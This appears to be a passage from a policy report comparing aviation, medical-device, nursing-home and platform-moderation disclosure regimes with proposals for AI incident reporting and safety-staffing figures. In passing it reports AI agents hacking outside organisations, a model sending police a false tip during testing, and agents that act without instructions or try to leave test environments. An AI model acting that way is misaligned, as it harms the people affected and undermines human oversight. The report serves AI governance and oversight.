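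After one alert in 2023, the FAA found that two of its charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. It scheduled a correction.

The sender also gets limited immunity. The FAA may not ask NASA who wrote a report or use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of the violation from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

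- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have known about it.

This waiver does not cover air traffic controllers who belong to a separate reporting programme. Reports of accidents and crimes are not confidential, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with names attached. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA bars the system's analysts from also working for the FAA or an airline.

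Suppose a pilot strays into closed airspace and reports it to NASA that evening. If radar recorded the flight, the FAA can still find a violation, but the pilot can show NASA's stamped receipt for the report and keep flying. If nobody else noticed, the FAA never learns who the pilot was, though other pilots may read how the mistake happened.

### What two million reports can show

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now generally receives more than 10,000, though the total for February 2026 was 8,846. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

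These totals can't show whether flying has become safer. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic. By 2023 the total was back to 106,087. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often mistake the reports for a statistically valid dataset. The FAA adds that a report represents what the sender believes they saw or experienced. Pilots who may have broken a rule also have an extra reason to file, so the database may overrepresent such mistakes.

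A single report can still establish that a hazard exists. The FAA could correct the faulty chart without knowing how many pilots had used it. NASA says the reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. But NASA calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable".

It is also unclear how many of the reports depend on confidentiality, because nobody ran a public version of the system alongside the confidential one. The misgivings of 1975 do suggest that a promise of immunity is not enough if the agency that makes it also enforces the rules. Confidential reporting also cannot reveal failures that nobody recognises, such as much of the harm that hospitals missed.

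### Europe requires the report and protects the reporter

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, controllers and ground staff to report events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, including near collisions, within 72 hours of learning of them. They normally tell their employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the authorities. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send its preliminary analysis within 30 days of the first report, and it should normally finish the analysis within three months. A voluntary channel covers all other events.

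In return, authorities and employers may not use the reports to assign blame. Governments generally must not bring legal proceedings over an unintentional breach they know about only from a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law can override it. People who deliberately fail to report an event when they have a duty to should also lose their protection, which gives them a reason to report before a colleague does.

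The public gets less information from aviation safety reports in Europe than in the United States. Each country must publish a yearly review without names, and may also publish anonymised reports. Only regulators and accident investigators can search the central European database directly. Others with a recognised interest in aviation safety must request information from it, and authorities received only 86 such requests up to the end of 2019.

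The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) reviewed the first years of the regulation. Annual reports to the central database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. The regulation's protections may have encouraged some of the additional reports, but it also extended the duty to report to organisations that European law had not previously covered. Accidents fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect. The Commission thought the regulation had probably helped, but could not separate its effect from those of other safety measures.

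The review also found problems that an AI scheme could easily have too. Eleven countries had not appointed a body to enforce the protections. In small organisations, readers could sometimes work out who was involved from the circumstances of an event. Some national authorities said they had little time to analyse reports after collecting and processing them.

### Accident investigators name the companies

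After a plane crash, independent investigators examine the evidence rather than relying on confidential reports, and they publish findings about the airline, the manufacturer and sometimes the regulator. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does this work, and it also examined the two fatal Ford crashes.

| Channel | Who knows who was involved? | What does the public get? | What is it for? |
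|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | NASA, until it removes the names | Selected reports without names | Finding hazards |
| Regulation 376/2014 | The employer knows the people, and the authorities know the company | A yearly review without names | Finding hazards and checking that companies fix them |
| Accident investigation | Everyone knows the companies | Full findings | Explaining a serious failure |

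Confidential and public reporting support each other. A public investigation uncovered the near miss that had preceded the TWA crash, and that discovery led to aviation's confidential reporting system. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes voluntary reports as a complement to mandatory and monitoring systems, and it accepts that voluntary systems must usually exclude crimes and deliberately unsafe acts from their protection. A government that copied only aviation's confidential system would lack the part that holds companies publicly accountable.

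### The device reports that surgeons couldn't see

For about two decades, the FDA let some medical device makers send it private quarterly spreadsheets summarising common problems instead of filing a public report on each one. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA said the programme was meant to reduce paperwork. MassDevice's *FDA hiding millions of adverse event reports from docs, public* says the exemptions covered about 100 devices whose problems the agency considered well known, and that Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, said he had "never heard anything about it".

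The people using the devices knew less about the problems. In 2016, the manufacturer Covidien filed 84 reports in the public database and nearly 10,000 in the hidden one, according to Naked Capitalism's *Opening of Formerly Secret FDA Database Exposes Medical Device Failures, Spurring Lawsuits* (2019). A doctor who checked the public database would have seen fewer than one in a hundred of the company's reports. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* describes surgeon Douglas Kwazneski, who saw a surgical stapler malfunction and then surveyed leading surgeons. More than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Kwazneski said the hidden reports "seemed like a cover-up".

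An investigation by journalists led the head of the FDA to promise to open the records, and in June 2019 the agency released 5.7 million reports, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, puts the number above six million. Until then, anyone who wanted the data had to file a freedom-of-information request, which could take up to two years. After the release, researchers and lawyers began to study the records, and lawsuits followed.

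The manufacturers had reported to the regulator, so defensive reporting does not explain what went wrong. No one can tell whether they would have filed fewer reports if the reports had been public. Keeping the reports from doctors did little to encourage candour, which was not the programme's purpose, and it denied doctors information they could have used to choose an instrument.

A doctor choosing a surgical stapler needs to know which model failed, but doesn't need the name of the nurse who reported it. NASA stopped removing the make and model of aircraft from its database in 1995, so readers can now learn about a product while the pilot stays anonymous. This compromise is harder for AI. Only Anthropic makes Claude, so a report that names the model also identifies the developer.

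### What AI companies tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a confidential channel for six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out three kinds of information that they may share:

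- weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards;
- attempts by outsiders to gain access to models or manipulate them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security, such as testing their own models or improving their safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update* says members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It does not say how many items they shared or who contributed them, so outsiders can't tell whether one company supplied most of the information.

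The events of 2026 give reason to doubt that members use the channel to report their own worst failures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all said that summer that their AI had hacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May, but Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. OpenAI may have shared something privately before then, but Anthropic says the announcement prompted its search.

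The Forum wants governments to keep information sharing separate from incident reporting. It argues that companies would share less if telling a competitor about a weakness could trigger a duty to tell the regulator. It also prefers voluntary channels for near misses. Companies that would have to file the reports have an interest in this position, but the argument about sharing is sound. A law can address this concern by making the incident, rather than the sharing, trigger the duty to report. A company whose agent broke into a hospital's network would then have to report the break-in whether or not it had told its competitors, and telling them would create no extra duty.

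On August 4, members of an Nvidia-organised alliance of more than 120 organisations proposed a broader private exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would collect confidential reports of security incidents and near misses. Its draft principles include prompt notice to affected organisations and governance that no single company controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested an international pilot, citing aviation's study of near misses.

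### How a combined scheme might work

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) set out CSET's proposal to combine mandatory, voluntary and public reports. They also wanted an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. They reviewed other industries and found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

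*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance think tank GovAI, goes further. It proposes making near-miss reports compulsory, covering models still in training or testing, and requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. It also proposes testing safe harbours, which are rules that protect a reporter from some penalties for what the report reveals. The paper notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but that EU rules did not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

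Legislators could combine these ideas with aviation's deadlines:

| Stage | Possible deadline | Who reads it? |
|---|---|---|
| Short notice of an incident | 72 hours after discovery | The regulator and anyone harmed |
| First analysis of the cause | 30 days | The regulator |
| Full findings on a severe incident | After an independent investigation | The public, with the company named |
| Near-miss report | 30 days | A neutral body, which publishes the lessons |

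Reporting in stages would answer one of the Forum's complaints, that short deadlines produce unreliable reports when officials expect a full explanation at once. A company could report within three days that its agent had entered another firm's servers, and explain the cause a month later.

OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, 2026. Under this timetable, it would have owed a notice by July 23 and a first analysis by August 19. It made a public statement on July 21 and published its technical report on August 26, so the scheme would have saved little time. The scheme would have made a larger difference by giving an investigator the right to ask about the warnings in May, which the first statement left out. Officials might also have learned of the German wiki incident in August, when OpenAI reportedly knew about it and the public did not.

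Deadlines that start at discovery would have helped less in another recent case. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police during testing in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. The police criticised the delay, but most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

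The United States has begun to build parts of such a scheme. In October, a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance with channels for reporting incidents and near misses. The guidance covers significant actions that an agent takes without instructions and that compromise its operator's controls, even if they affect nobody outside the company. That is much broader than California's definition. But companies may be as wary of a task force that demands disclosure as pilots were of the FAA before it brought in NASA.

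### Can the law protect a report without excusing the failure?

The waiver in NASA's system protects individuals. Without it, a pilot who admits to a mistake could lose their licence, and letting an honest pilot keep flying does the public little harm. AI reporting laws instead require companies to report. If an AI system injures someone, the victim wants to know whether the company was at fault and should pay, but a similar waiver could stop regulators from penalising the company.

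Aviation has disclosure schemes for companies. FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) invites manufacturers to disclose apparent violations, and another programme covers other aviation businesses. The terms are less generous than those for pilots. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that the FAA need not accept the deal and can shut a company down if the disclosure raises doubts about its competence. Companies also disclose directly to the FAA, whereas pilots send their reports to NASA and the FAA does not normally see them.

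A better approach is to protect the report but still allow penalties for the conduct it describes. European aviation law partly does this, since it limits what authorities can do with a report but leaves victims' lawsuits to national law. For AI, a court might exclude the company's report from evidence but still order the company to hand over its logs, emails and test results. An injured person could then prove the same facts without the report.

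The wording of such a rule would matter. The FAA may not use a pilot's report "or information derived therefrom". If an AI law copied that phrase, a company could report everything it knew on the first day and later argue that investigators had found each incriminating log only because of its report. A narrower rule would protect only the company's report, not records that already existed. It would also have to require companies to preserve those records, as GovAI recommends.

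Even a narrow confidentiality rule fails if victims never learn of the incident, because they can't sue over a break-in they don't know about. The regulator should therefore never keep an incident secret from the people it harmed.

Keeping incident reports out of court can also weaken prevention. In the earlier example of a company that considers only money, concealing an incident cost $1 million on average and reporting it publicly cost $2 million, so the company concealed its incidents. If keeping the report out of court cut the cost of reporting to $0.8 million, the company would report again, but it would spend at most $0.8 million to prevent each incident, instead of $1 million. Heavier penalties for concealment could lead the company to report without weakening prevention, provided that someone was likely to discover concealed incidents.

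Protecting reports of near misses sacrifices much less, because there is no victim to compensate. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and a safeguard stops it, punishing the company would achieve little, and other developers could learn from how the agent nearly got out. Protection should be strongest for these reports. It should also cover the engineers who write them, since their position is much like that of a pilot who fears losing a licence.

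Anonymity will be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but perhaps a dozen people at an AI company know about a particular test, and their managers could guess who reported it. Legal protection against dismissal would matter more to those employees than having their names removed from reports.

A collection of near-miss reports would also attract attackers, because it would describe safeguards that almost failed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on feedback from 23 experts, which included warnings that reports about AI agents could leak and that attackers could target the reporting system itself. The body holding the reports could publish the general lesson at once and release the technical details once developers had fixed the weakness. It would need a fixed release date, or the details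 could stay hidden for as long as the FDA's spreadsheets did.

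## What would published safety-staffing figures show?

Published safety-staffing figures would mostly reflect how each company defines "safety", unless a law fixed the definition and somebody checked the count. American nursing homes must submit payroll records of nurses' hours, and those records showed shortages that did not appear in the homes' own summaries. Frontier AI developers publish nothing similar, and only one company gave any numbers when a journalist and a non-profit asked for them in 2026.

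Unlike most incident reports, staffing records could give warning before a failure occurs, but only if more safety staff means fewer failures.

### What AI companies disclose

The California, New York and Illinois laws do not require developers to report how many safety staff they have, and the main federal bills focus on other matters. The EU's Code of Practice goes slightly further. Signatories must give the people who manage serious risks enough staff, money and computing power, but signatories don't have to publish the amounts.

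The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades nine developers on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the index, it asked each company to name its technical safety teams, say whether they worked on immediate product safety or longer-term research, and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff in each team, counting each person only once.

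Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a staff number. It reported "10+" people on a team that works on product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named teams and linked to their work. The published responses include no answer from Google DeepMind to the staffing question. A list of team names shows which problems a company has chosen to study, but not how many people work on them.

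The best-known outside estimate comes from a Bloomberg Opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Parmy Olson asked four developers for staff figures, and none supplied them. She then turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers business data from the web. According to the version of the column in Mint, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. It found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000.

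The estimate could be too low or too high. Glass.ai would have missed people who don't describe their work online. The firm tried to include people with titles such as "member of technical staff", but it's hard to tell from such a title what someone does. It also counted safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. Many of those participants are outsiders, so they don't belong in a share of employees.

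OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimate was too low, but again declined to give their own figures. xAI did not respond. Anthropic said Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff at the company "materially understates" the number whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

Anthropic's objection is plausible, because an engineer who secures a company's servers or builds its monitoring software may not use the word "safety" in a profile. But the companies have payroll records and could have corrected the estimate. Without their figures, outsiders can't tell whether Glass.ai missed 20 people at Anthropic or 500.

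Anthropic's securities filing is useful only for total headcount. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 30, 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. An investor can use the total to calculate revenue per employee, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts at more than $6.6 million over 12 months. A draft of the filing did not disclose how much Anthropic had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The draft did disclose that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, so an investor or regulator might want to know how the company divides them.

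Glass.ai's count of 119 people working on safety at Anthropic dates from March, while the filing's count of 5,300 employees dates from September. The company's workforce grew more than fivefold in 21 months, so dividing the first number by the second, which gives 2.2%, could badly misstate the share of employees who work on safety, even if both numbers were right.

### One company, three percentages

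Suppose an AI company has 2,000 employees. It could honestly publish any of these figures:

| Who counts as safety staff? | People | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who work full time on making models safe | 40 | 2% |
| Those researchers, plus staff who test models, investigate misuse and protect the weights | 160 | 8% |
| All of the above, plus engineers and others whose jobs include reducing risk | 600 | 30% |

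People already use all three definitions. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an independent count of technical safety researchers, used a definition close to the first and put the number at 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. Glass.ai's approach was closer to the second, and Anthropic's reply to Olson resembles the third. If three companies each chose the definition that suited them, the one with the smallest published share might have the most people working full time on safety.

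A fixed definition would help, but a company could still relabel its staff. Suppose a law adopted the second definition, and the company also employed 100 engineers who train its models to follow instructions more accurately. That work improves the product, and it also makes the models less likely to do something their users didn't want. If the company renamed this group "alignment engineering" and counted it as safety staff, the published share would rise from 8% to 13% without anyone doing different work.

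Relabelling work as safety work need not be dishonest, because a lot of AI research improves both safety and capability. This overlap also makes the label hard for an auditor to challenge. An auditor can check that the company employs 100 people, but would have to read their work to judge its purpose, and the engineers themselves might disagree about that.

Sales hiring can distort the share in the opposite direction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed job adverts and found that sales and related roles had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's vacancies over a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Suppose the company in the table doubles to 4,000 employees, mainly by hiring salespeople, and expands its safety staff from 160 to 240. Its safety share falls from 8% to 6%, even though it has 50% more safety staff. Comparing safety staff with the people who build models,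 instead of with all employees, would avoid this problem.

### Nursing homes had to show their payroll

American nursing homes used to report their own staffing for a two-week period around their annual inspection, and officials did little to check the reports. Since 2017 the homes have had to submit daily data drawn from payroll records, as *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* explains. The data give the hours worked by each type of staff, whether the home or a staffing agency employed them, and the number of residents each day, according to *Examination of Staffing Shortages at US Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. In spring 2018, the agency that runs Medicare began using the data for the staffing figures on its public website for comparing homes.

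Kaiser Health News compared the two methods that July. Seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the payroll method than they had previously reported, and the average decrease was 12%. Some of that gap could be innocent, since two weeks may not represent a whole year. Medicare also gave its lowest staffing rating to almost 1,400 homes because they had too little registered-nurse coverage or had not supplied the payroll data to show they had enough.

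In *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (2019), Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski used a year of the new records to see what the old ones had missed. More than half of the homes met the staffing level Medicare expected for their residents' needs on fewer than one day in five. Staffing also rose around the annual inspection and fell afterwards, so the old data had been collected at the time of year when staffing was likely to be highest.

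Staffing was also weak at weekends. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, followed about 15,650 homes from 2017 to 2018. Staff provided an average of 3.85 hours of care per resident per day, including 0.66 hours from registered nurses. Total staffing was about 17% lower at weekends than on weekdays, and registered nurses' hours were 38% lower. That works out at about 44 minutes of registered nursing per resident on a weekday and 28 minutes on a weekend day. A yearly average would have hidden this difference from residents' families.

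Even the payroll-based figures leave things out. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* found that Medicare's official measure of staff turnover misses a growing group of short-term workers, so a home that relies on them could look stable. *Association of Staffing Instability With Quality of Nursing Home Care*, which covered 93% of the country's nursing homes, argues that regulators should also look at how often a home falls below its usual staffing, since homes with the same average can differ widely in how often this happens.

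It is less clear that publishing better figures led homes to hire more nurses. *Medicaid payment rates and nursing home staffing levels across ownership types* reports average staffing of 3.76 hours per resident day in 2022, slightly less than Williams and colleagues had found for 2017 and 2018. This comparison is a poor test because homes lost both staff and residents during the pandemic, and staffing might have fallen further without publication. For the same reason, it is hard to say how publication affected residents' health. The payroll data did make the record more accurate, and they gave Medicare grounds to downgrade homes it might otherwise have rated too highly.

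For AI companies, nursing homes' payroll records are a more useful precedent than their published ratings. A company that reported safety staff from its payroll, with job codes and dates, could not report only the two weeks when its staffing looked best. But payroll records show only who worked and for how long. They work well for nursing homes because everyone agrees what a registered nurse is, and they would be less useful for AI companies without a similarly agreed definition of safety staff.

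### Patients per nurse in New Jersey

New Jersey passed a law in 2005 that made hospitals publish their staffing levels. Pamela de Cordova and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Public Reporting Legislation of Nurse Staffing*, studied quarterly reports from just over 70 hospitals between 2008 and 2015. The number of patients per registered nurse fell in 10 of the 13 types of unit they examined.

The hospitals' answers to a separate industry survey showed a similar trend, which makes it less likely that they had merely improved the figures they sent to the state. But the study had no comparison group outside New Jersey, and hospitals elsewhere might have been hiring more nurses too. Its data also began three years after the law passed. The ratio does not account for how ill the patients were. A unit that went from six patients per nurse to five would not be safer if its patients had become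 much sicker.

The study is therefore weaker evidence that publication works than the research on American mines, which compared owners who had to disclose with owners who didn't. But it shows that a state can collect a simple staffing ratio from every hospital for years, in a form outsiders can follow.

### Content moderators, language by language

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish how many people they assign to content moderation, broken down by official EU language, and to describe the moderators' qualifications and training. This may be the closest existing parallel to a published count of AI safety staff, because the companies are large technology firms and the work is partly automated.

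The first reports, in late 2023, showed big differences between platforms. An EU official told Reuters that X had 2,294 moderators, compared with 6,125 at TikTok and 16,974 at YouTube. These totals are hard to compare because the platforms differ in size and content type, and because English-speaking moderators may spend most of the day on posts from Americans.

Officials learned more from changes within one company. X's next report showed that it had cut its moderation team by almost 20% and covered 7 EU languages, down from 11. In May 2024, the European Commission cited both figures when it formally demanded more information about X's moderation. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, because a regulator noticed a staff cut in a published record and used its legal powers to ask the company to explain it.

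The division by language mattered because moderators are not interchangeable. If none of a platform's 2,000 moderators reads Bulgarian, harmful posts in Bulgarian may stay up. AI safety staff also specialize. An expert on biological weapons can't easily replace someone who studies deceptive models, so a single company-wide count could hide the absence of either.

The moderator counts can't show whether users became safer. X might have replaced some moderators with better software or left more harmful posts online. To measure results rather than effort, an official would need to test how quickly the platform removed illegal posts in each language.

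### What listed companies write about their staff

Since November 2020, companies registered with the SEC have had to describe their workforce ("human capital") in their annual reports if the information is material. They must give the number of employees and describe any measures or goals that managers focus on in running the business. The SEC chose not to define human capital or prescribe a set of figures, because it thought useful measures would differ between industries.

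*Human Capital Disclosure* (2021), by Amit Batish and colleagues, including researchers at Stanford, found that most companies' first disclosures under the rule used standard wording and that few companies gave many numbers. A company could comply by writing that it valued its people and worked hard to keep them, without disclosing how many had left.

A general duty for AI companies to "describe their safety resources" would probably have the same outcome. The survey answers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already resemble these disclosures. Once Anthropic files annual reports with the SEC, they will have to give its total headcount, but the rule would require a safety-staffing figure only if managers used one to run the business and considered it material.

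### Why a nurse's hour is easier to interpret

Linda Aiken and colleagues (2002) studied surgical patients in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals and found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with a 7% increase in the odds of dying within 30 days. In nursing homes, a large body of research links higher staffing to better inspection results and better outcomes for residents, according to *Daily Variation in Nursing Home Staffing and Its Association With Quality Measures*. Richer or better-run institutions may also employ more nurses, so staffing may not explain all of the difference. But the pattern is consistent, and it makes sense that a nurse with fewer patients would notice sooner when one of them got worse.

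No similar body of evidence connects the number of safety staff at AI companies to the harm their products cause. Such evidence would be hard to produce because frontier developers are few and their incident counts are confidential or incomplete.

Nursing also has a standard role. Registered nurses need a licence, which requires specified training and an exam, so an hour of a registered nurse's time in Ohio is roughly comparable to one in Texas. AI safety researchers have no such licence, so one company might give the title to a scientist with a decade of experience and another to a recent graduate who checks a chatbot's answers against a list.

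The denominator is also obvious in a nursing home. If the number of residents doubles, the home needs about twice as many hours of care. The need for safety research doesn't grow with use this way, because a single discovery can protect every user of a model. Anthropic's "constitution", the document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave, had one main author, according to Mint. Olson treats this as a sign of underinvestment, and it may be, but it also shows that headcount is a poor measure of influence, since a second author would not have doubled the document's effect.

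Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of research effort because AI now does much of the research. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Ten safety researchers who direct hundreds of agents could accomplish more than 50 who work without them. A safety team that stayed the same size while the rest of the company added thousands of agents might have far more work to check.

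Some safety jobs have a caseload, and for these a staffing ratio could be as informative as nurses' hours. Anthropic's monitoring systems sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Suppose a company has four reviewers who each work 35 hours a week, so they can spend 2.8 hours on each of 50 weekly cases. If a year later it has twice as many reviewers but 500 cases a week, the time available for each case has fallen to about 34 minutes.

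A company could improve this ratio by sending its reviewers fewer cases, so readers would also need to know how many cases the monitoring software flagged and how the company decided which ones a human should see. With that information, readers could use hours per case to spot overloaded reviewers, and an auditor could check the ratio against payroll records and case logs.

### Computing power for safety work

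In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they divide their computing power, rather than their staff, along with how much research AI performs and how well they oversee their agents. Anthropic also planned to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such figures.

According to The Indian Express, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out. When work served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so it called the figures conservative.

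This is the relabelling problem again, although here the company chose the classification that lowered its own figure. If another 10% of the computing power had gone to work with both purposes, Anthropic could have reported 16% instead of 6% by counting that work. A competitor that counted it would appear almost three times as committed to safety, even though both companies had divided their resources in the same way.

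Computing power has some advantages as a measure, because a company's systems already record which jobs use its chips and the figure reflects work by agents as well as people. But Business Today reports that Anthropic cautioned that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing. A team that interviews users who came to harm, for example, might need almost no chips. One week is also a small sample, because a single large training run could greatly change the shares. There is also no standard method that would make two companies' figures comparable.

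Regularly published figures could at least expose a broken promise. In 2023, OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team to study how to control very capable AI and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. According to Mint, OpenAI had dissolved the team within a year and its two leaders had left. Quarterly figures on computing power would have shown outsiders how much of the 20% the team received.

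*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes that developers devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. Auditors would check that each company published all the code and results from that share, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to decide whether each project counted as safety. A company that used the share to build a better product would be giving that work away to competitors.

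The proposal is clever because it gives companies something to lose by relabelling, which no definition of safety staff can do. Its weak point is probably the exceptions it would need for research that could be dangerous to publish, such as work on how a model might help make a biological weapon or how agents evade monitoring. Companies would have a reason to stretch any exception to cover commercially valuable work, and an auditor would again have to judge what the work was for.

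### Departures and vacancies

Departures are easier to define than safety work, because payroll records show whether somebody has left. Researchers have for decades associated high turnover in nursing homes with poor care. If an AI company lost half of its safety team in six months, outsiders would have an obvious reason to ask why.

The departure rate is unreliable for small teams, though. Suppose each person in a team of 20 has a 15% chance of leaving in a year for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer or a move. The chance that at least five will leave is about one in six, and a newspaper could then accurately report that at least a quarter of the team had left. A company could also lower its departure rate by moving people to other teams instead of letting them go, so a useful record would have to include transfers out of safety work.

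The reasons people leave are often more informative than the number who do. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Zoe Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI, warned that it was designing its models to hold users' attention to the detriment of their welfare. A quarterly table would have recorded each as one departure. It also could not have established why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Agreements that stop former staff from criticising a company would make departure figures still harder to interpret, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta has enforced one.

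Outsiders can count job vacancies without the company's help. Epoch AI used them to track changes in what developers were hiring for, and researchers could do the same for safety roles. But an advert shows an intention to hire, and one advert may lead to ten appointments or none. A rise in safety vacancies could mean that a company is expanding its safety team or that people keep leaving it.

### Who can stop a release?

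A large safety team may still have little influence over whether its company releases a dangerous model. Former employees told Olson that they had rarely seen a developer hold back a model over safety concerns. This could mean that the models were safe enough, or that people with doubts could not act on them.

The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews serious risks. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of senior executives. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

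Timing also affects a team's authority. OpenAI said in the survey that outside safety tests had finished only after many teams inside the company were using the model. Those tests could have delayed the public release, but they came too late to prevent harm from internal use. The attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later came from models that OpenAI had not released.

A law could require each developer to publish who has the authority to stop a release or an internal deployment, who can overrule that decision, and how often each has happened. These facts are easier to check than the share of staff who work on safety, because an auditor can compare them with board minutes and release records. Publishing them would also have revealed the uncertainty at Google DeepMind, which a headcount could not have done.

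The number of stopped releases would still be hard to interpret. A company that reported none might have a weak safety team, or its engineers might fix problems before anyone had to intervene. If the company expected criticism for each halt, managers might persuade reviewers to call it a routine delay. A record of overruled objections would be harder to excuse. If reviewers objected to three releases in a year and executives went ahead with all three, a regulator could ask to see the objections and the executives' reasons, regardless of how many safety staff the company employed.

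## How do frontier developers differ from other AI providers?

There are few frontier developers, their most serious incidents are rare, and often only their own staff can detect those incidents. Other providers are far more numerous. Their systems usually fail at a customer's site, and several companies each hold some of the facts. Publishing incident records would therefore give readers a handful of frontier cases to study individually and a large but incomplete collection of reports about other providers.

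| Condition | Frontier developers | Other providers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Around a dozen | Many, spread across industries |
| Incidents | Rare, but one could affect many organisations | More frequent, usually harming a few people each |
| Who can detect them | Mainly the developer, sometimes a victim or outside tester | Mainly deployers and the people they serve |
| Where they occur | Often in testing or internal use, before release | Mostly in ordinary use, after sale |
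| Sensitive details | Ways round safeguards and security controls | Personal data and trade secrets |
| Capacity to comply | Large legal and engineering teams | From multinationals to start-ups with a few staff |
| Who can act | Attorneys general, the EU's AI Office, large business customers | Sector regulators, buyers, injured people in court |

The number of frontier developers depends on the definition. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published a policy for managing severe risks from their models, though some may train models too small for the state laws to cover. By contrast, American regulators have authorised more than 1,300 AI medical devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

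Frontier developers also sell ordinary products, so they share some problems with other AI providers. A chatbot from OpenAI can give a user harmful advice, just as a small company's chatbot can. Only the most serious events, which state laws call critical safety incidents, are rare.

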